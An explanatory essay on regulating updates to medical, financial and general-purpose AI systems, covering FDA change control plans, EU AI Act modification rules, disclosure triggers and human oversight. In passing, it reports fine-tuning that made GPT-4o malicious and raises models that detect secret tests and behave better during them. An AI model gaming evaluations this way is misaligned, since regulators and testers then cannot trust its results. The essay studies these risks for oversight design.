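In the US, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan when it asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a medical device. If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without asking again, including those that would normally need a new application. The FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued in August 2025), explains what to put in a plan. It isn't binding, but the plans have a basis in federal law.

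A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes and the performance the manufacturer expects after each one. The FDA recommends that the plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks fixed in advance. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

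Suppose the maker of the lung-scan tool sells it in the US, with a plan to retrain the model every year on new scans. The protocol requires a test on scans from hospitals that didn't supply training data, and the new version passes if it misses no more than 50 of every 1,000 clots. The June update misses 40, so the maker records the result, updates the tool's labelling and releases the new version without having to ask the FDA.

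But on older scanners, this update misses 60 of every 1,000 clots, up from 40 with the previous version. The FDA tells manufacturers to consider all the patients and settings a device is meant for, so a careful reviewer would have asked for a separate pass mark for each type of scanner. With a limit of 40 on older scanners, the update would have failed. The plan protects patients at hospitals with older scanners only if someone considered them before the update was made.

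The size of the test matters too. Suppose the maker tests the update on 200 clots from older scanners and allows 8 misses, or 4%. A version that really misses 6% will still pass about 15% of the time. If the maker produces five such versions and tests each on fresh scans, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.56

so the protocol should also limit the number of attempts, or demand a stricter result after each failure.

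If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA says this would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency can have devices seized or ask a court for an injunction. A significant change that isn't in the plan, such as teaching the tool to look for tumours, probably needs a new application, and a change to the plan itself generally does too.

Many US medical devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, a manufacturer has to compare its new device with the version before those changes, unless the FDA has since cleared the changed version in a new application. Without this rule, a series of small changes that the agency never examined individually could become the standard for the next device.

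The FDA is also willing to consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set limits on those changes. This could allow devices that learn in use, though the agency acknowledges that these devices are more complex to review.

The FDA says manufacturers have shown strong interest in these plans since it proposed them in 2019. Outsiders will have trouble judging how well the plans work. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits of past and current FDA submissions, which found that manufacturers persistently left out technical details needed to evaluate a model's reliability and how it had changed.

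### When does an update create a new system in Europe?

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so the definition covers both systems that keep learning and systems with fixed weights. The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that score people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain products.

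Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data, logs and human oversight. An independent body does this for some products, but for many systems the provider does it, so these systems may be sold without outside approval.

The provider needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. A change counts as one if it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. It also counts if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the requirements. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count. The American and European rules therefore lead to similar results for the lung-scan tool:

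| Change | FDA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Planned retraining that passes its tests | No new application | No new assessment |
| Planned retraining, released after failing a test | Breach of the plan, probably needs a new application | New assessment if it affects compliance |
| Unplanned new source of training data | New application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | New assessment if it affects compliance |
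| Looking for tumours as well as clots | New application | New assessment, because the purpose has changed |

The Act also has rules for the time between assessments. Providers of systems that keep learning must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Bank B's loan program has a problem of this kind, because it gets no repayment records from the people it refuses. Providers must also keep collecting data on how their systems perform after sale.

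High-risk systems must record events automatically, and both their providers and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Six months would have been long enough for OpenAI to find the Medicare break-in, but if a patient decides to sue after a year, the hospital might have deleted the log.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Systems already on sale before the relevant date mostly stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. Their providers therefore have a reason to avoid significant design changes, much as fear of liability might discourage a supplier from updating its model.

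### How much retraining makes someone a provider?

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. A vendor that fine-tunes another company's model might become a provider, with duties of its own. The European Commission's guidelines suggest treating the vendor as a provider if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model.

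A vendor can calculate this threshold, but very few vendors will ever reach it. The largest *K2-Horizon* model trained on 17 trillion tokens before its later stages. The computing power needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so a vendor would have to train this one on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o malicious with a dataset of 6,000 examples. At an assumed 500 tokens each, that's 3 million tokens, and the threshold is nearly two million times larger.

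Afdideh and colleagues report a similar objection by Hacker and Holweg, who point to two methods that can change a model's behaviour substantially with hardly any computing power. Knowledge editing changes particular facts stored in the model, and activation steering alters its internal state while it runs. Changing a system prompt requires no training.

The Commission's threshold is defensible because it only decides who takes on the duties of a model provider, and it would make little sense to impose these on every hospital that fine-tunes a model on a few hundred chats. A vendor that stays below the threshold may still have duties under the high-risk rules, depending on how people use its product. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, so neither the vendor nor its customers should assume a change is safe because it used little computing power.

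### Banks that check their own models

US bank regulators take a different approach, in which each bank evaluates its own models. For 15 years the main guidance was the Federal Reserve letter SR 11-7, which many articles on AI in finance still cite. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026, and two other bank regulators issued the same text.

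Under the new guidance, a bank generally validates a model before its first use. The bank examines the model's design, compares its predictions with actual outcomes, and keeps monitoring it as customers, products and markets change. If the model's performance worsens, the bank may recalibrate it, rebuild it or adjust its output. Experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made should challenge the model throughout its life.

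This suits a changing system well, because the checks continue after approval. The guidance also deals sensibly with opacity. If a bank can't evaluate a model's theory, it can use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. A bank that buys a model may never see the vendor's code or data, but it should still test whether the model works for its own customers.

But the guidance is weak. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the Federal Reserve and the other agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". A large bank therefore has detailed guidance for a neural network that scores loan applications, but only a general reminder to apply suitable controls to a chatbot that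 discusses those loans with customers. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI.

### Which changes should people hear about?

All these rules allow some changes that nobody has to reassess. In Ferrario and Hatherley's example, the stroke system stayed within its approved limits when it began to recommend more transfers for some older patients, but the doctors still needed to know about the change.

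Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers that would replace vague terms such as "material change".

| Trigger | Example | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A benchmark score jumps past a threshold, or the model gains a dangerous ability | Evaluate the system again in full |
| Behavioural drift | Answers to a large set of prompts shift measurably | Update the documentation |
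| Component | The provider changes a system prompt, safety classifier, router or tool | Log the change and disclose it within a set time |

The component trigger is the most useful addition because it applies even when the weights haven't changed and nobody has measured a difference in behaviour. It would have made Anthropic disclose both the lower default effort in Claude Code and the prompt line that limited the length of responses. The third fault, the bug that kept deleting Claude's reasoning, would probably have escaped all three triggers at first. Anthropic didn't yet know about the bug, so it could have honestly disclosed the change as a way to save time. Test prompts would have revealed the bug only if the testers had left a session idle for over an hour and then resumed it.

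Ferrario and Hatherley concentrate on changes that are too small to require a new assessment. The developer keeps a profile, m, which is a list of measurements such as accuracy and how well the system works for particular groups. After each update it compares the new profile with the one at deployment and informs users if

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

where t₀ is the time of deployment, tᵢ is the time of the update, Δ measures how far apart the profiles are, and ε is a threshold that suits the situation. The simplest Δ adds up the absolute differences.

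Suppose the stroke system's AUROC rises from 0.90 to 0.91, the share of a group of older patients it recommends transferring rises from 0.25 to 0.40, and ε is 0.05. If the profile includes both figures, Δ is 0.01 + 0.15 = 0.16 and the doctors get a notice, but if it includes only the AUROC, Δ is 0.01 and they don't. As with the FDA's pass marks, the change in how the system treats these patients is caught only if someone thought to measure that group in advance.

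Comparing each version with the one at deployment keeps many small changes from adding up unnoticed. But it has a flaw, which shows up if a later update reverses an earlier one. In this example, the profile is only the share of older patients the system selects for transfer, and the threshold is still 0.05.

| Version | Share | Gap from deployment | Gap from previous version | Gap from last announced version |
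|---|---|---|---|---|
| At deployment | 0.25 | | | |
| Update 1 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Update 2 | 0.33 | 0.08, notice | 0.04 | 0.08, notice |
| Update 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.08, notice | 0.08, notice |

Under Ferrario and Hatherley's rule, doctors hear about update 2 and get used to it, but nobody warns them when update 3 undoes it. If update 3 had kept the share at 0.33 instead, they would have received another notice although nothing had changed since the previous notice. The developer could avoid both problems by comparing each update with the version doctors last heard about.

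### Do the triggers survive contact with practice?

A doctor who uses ten learned systems, each updated monthly, would get 120 notices a year if every update produced one, and she would probably stop reading them. Ferrario and Hatherley would therefore give different people different amounts of detail. The doctor would get a short banner on the screen where she makes the decision, the hospital's risk managers would get a structured summary, and auditors would get the full record with test results. This fits well with the component trigger, since a provider could log every change for auditors and interrupt doctors only for the few that affect them.

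They also want a record that the hospital received and acknowledged each notice. This would help an investigator, but a hurried doctor may dismiss a banner without reading it. If the patient then comes to harm, the record could put the doctor in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Developers can also train a model for the test, even without intending to deceive. If a regulator always uses the same 1,000 prompts, engineers may fix whatever the test catches, keeping the answers to those prompts steady while the model's other answers change. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, which would reduce the problem but not remove it. They also want legal protection for outsiders who test products in good faith, because providers' terms of service could otherwise discourage such tests. Even secret tests won't help much if a model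 can detect them and behaves better during them.

The thresholds are unsettled. The numbers in Abraham and Bucknall's proposal are only illustrations, and Ferrario and Hatherley leave the choice of measurements and of ε to be justified case by case. Providers know their systems best, so they would probably have to propose the numbers, but they also benefit from high thresholds. A regulator could at least require them to publish the thresholds before the update, so that outsiders could check whether a provider should have sent a notice.

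Changes outside the weights are harder to cover completely. Memory isn't among the components that Abraham and Bucknall list, so the note that gave one clinic's assistant the wrong five-day rule wouldn't trigger a disclosure. The developer wouldn't find the note by testing its own copy of the model, which doesn't have it. Ferrario and Hatherley would compare profiles only when the developer releases an update, so their rule would also miss a system that gets worse because the patients have changed. Only continuous monitoring where people use the system could detect either problem.

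Other companies can also extend a system in ways its developer doesn't know about. Goemans and colleagues consider cases where someone connects a model to restricted assets that the developer never had, such as a government's classified data or undisclosed software vulnerabilities. The developer can't test this combination before release, and the government is unlikely to announce it. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers estimate what people with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, and that regulators also look at the companies that build on models or host them. They would keep pre-release tests as one safeguard among several.

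### Can someone oversee a system she can't explain?

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. The organisation that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

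The list doesn't require an overseer to explain how the weights produced a particular answer. If it did, nobody could lawfully oversee a large neural network. But an overseer who can't explain the answers may have trouble telling which ones are wrong, and overriding them can then do more harm than good.

Suppose a system gets 5 of every 100 cases wrong. An overseer overrides a share h of the wrong answers, which corrects them, and a share f of the right answers, which makes them wrong. The number of errors is then

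5(1 − h) + 95f

and she improves on the system only if h is more than 19 times f. If she catches half of its errors but also overrides 5% of its correct answers, there are 2.5 + 4.75 = 7.25 errors instead of 5. If she overrides only 1% of the correct answers, there are about 3.5. The better the system is, the more selective she has to be.

An update can immediately make a good overseer a bad one. If she has learned to distrust the stroke system's advice about one group of patients, and the new version makes its mistakes about a different group, h falls and f rises, though she works as carefully as before. A notice that names the affected group helps her more than a technical explanation of the retraining would.

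Overseeing the whole system is easier. In April 2020, hospital staff in Michigan switched off the sepsis alerts after nurses told them there were too many alarms. The staff had the authority to do this and didn't need to know what any of the model's weights did. Someone who tracks error rates, reads update notices and can stop the system can therefore do a large part of the job without being able to explain individual outputs.

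Catching individual errors requires evidence from outside the system. A radiologist has this if she reads a scan before seeing the tool's result, because she can then look again if her reading differs from it. If she sees the result first and has only a few seconds per scan, she will mostly repeat the tool's mistakes. A hospital that takes the duty seriously would have her read first, but this takes longer, and the hospital may have bought the tool to save time.
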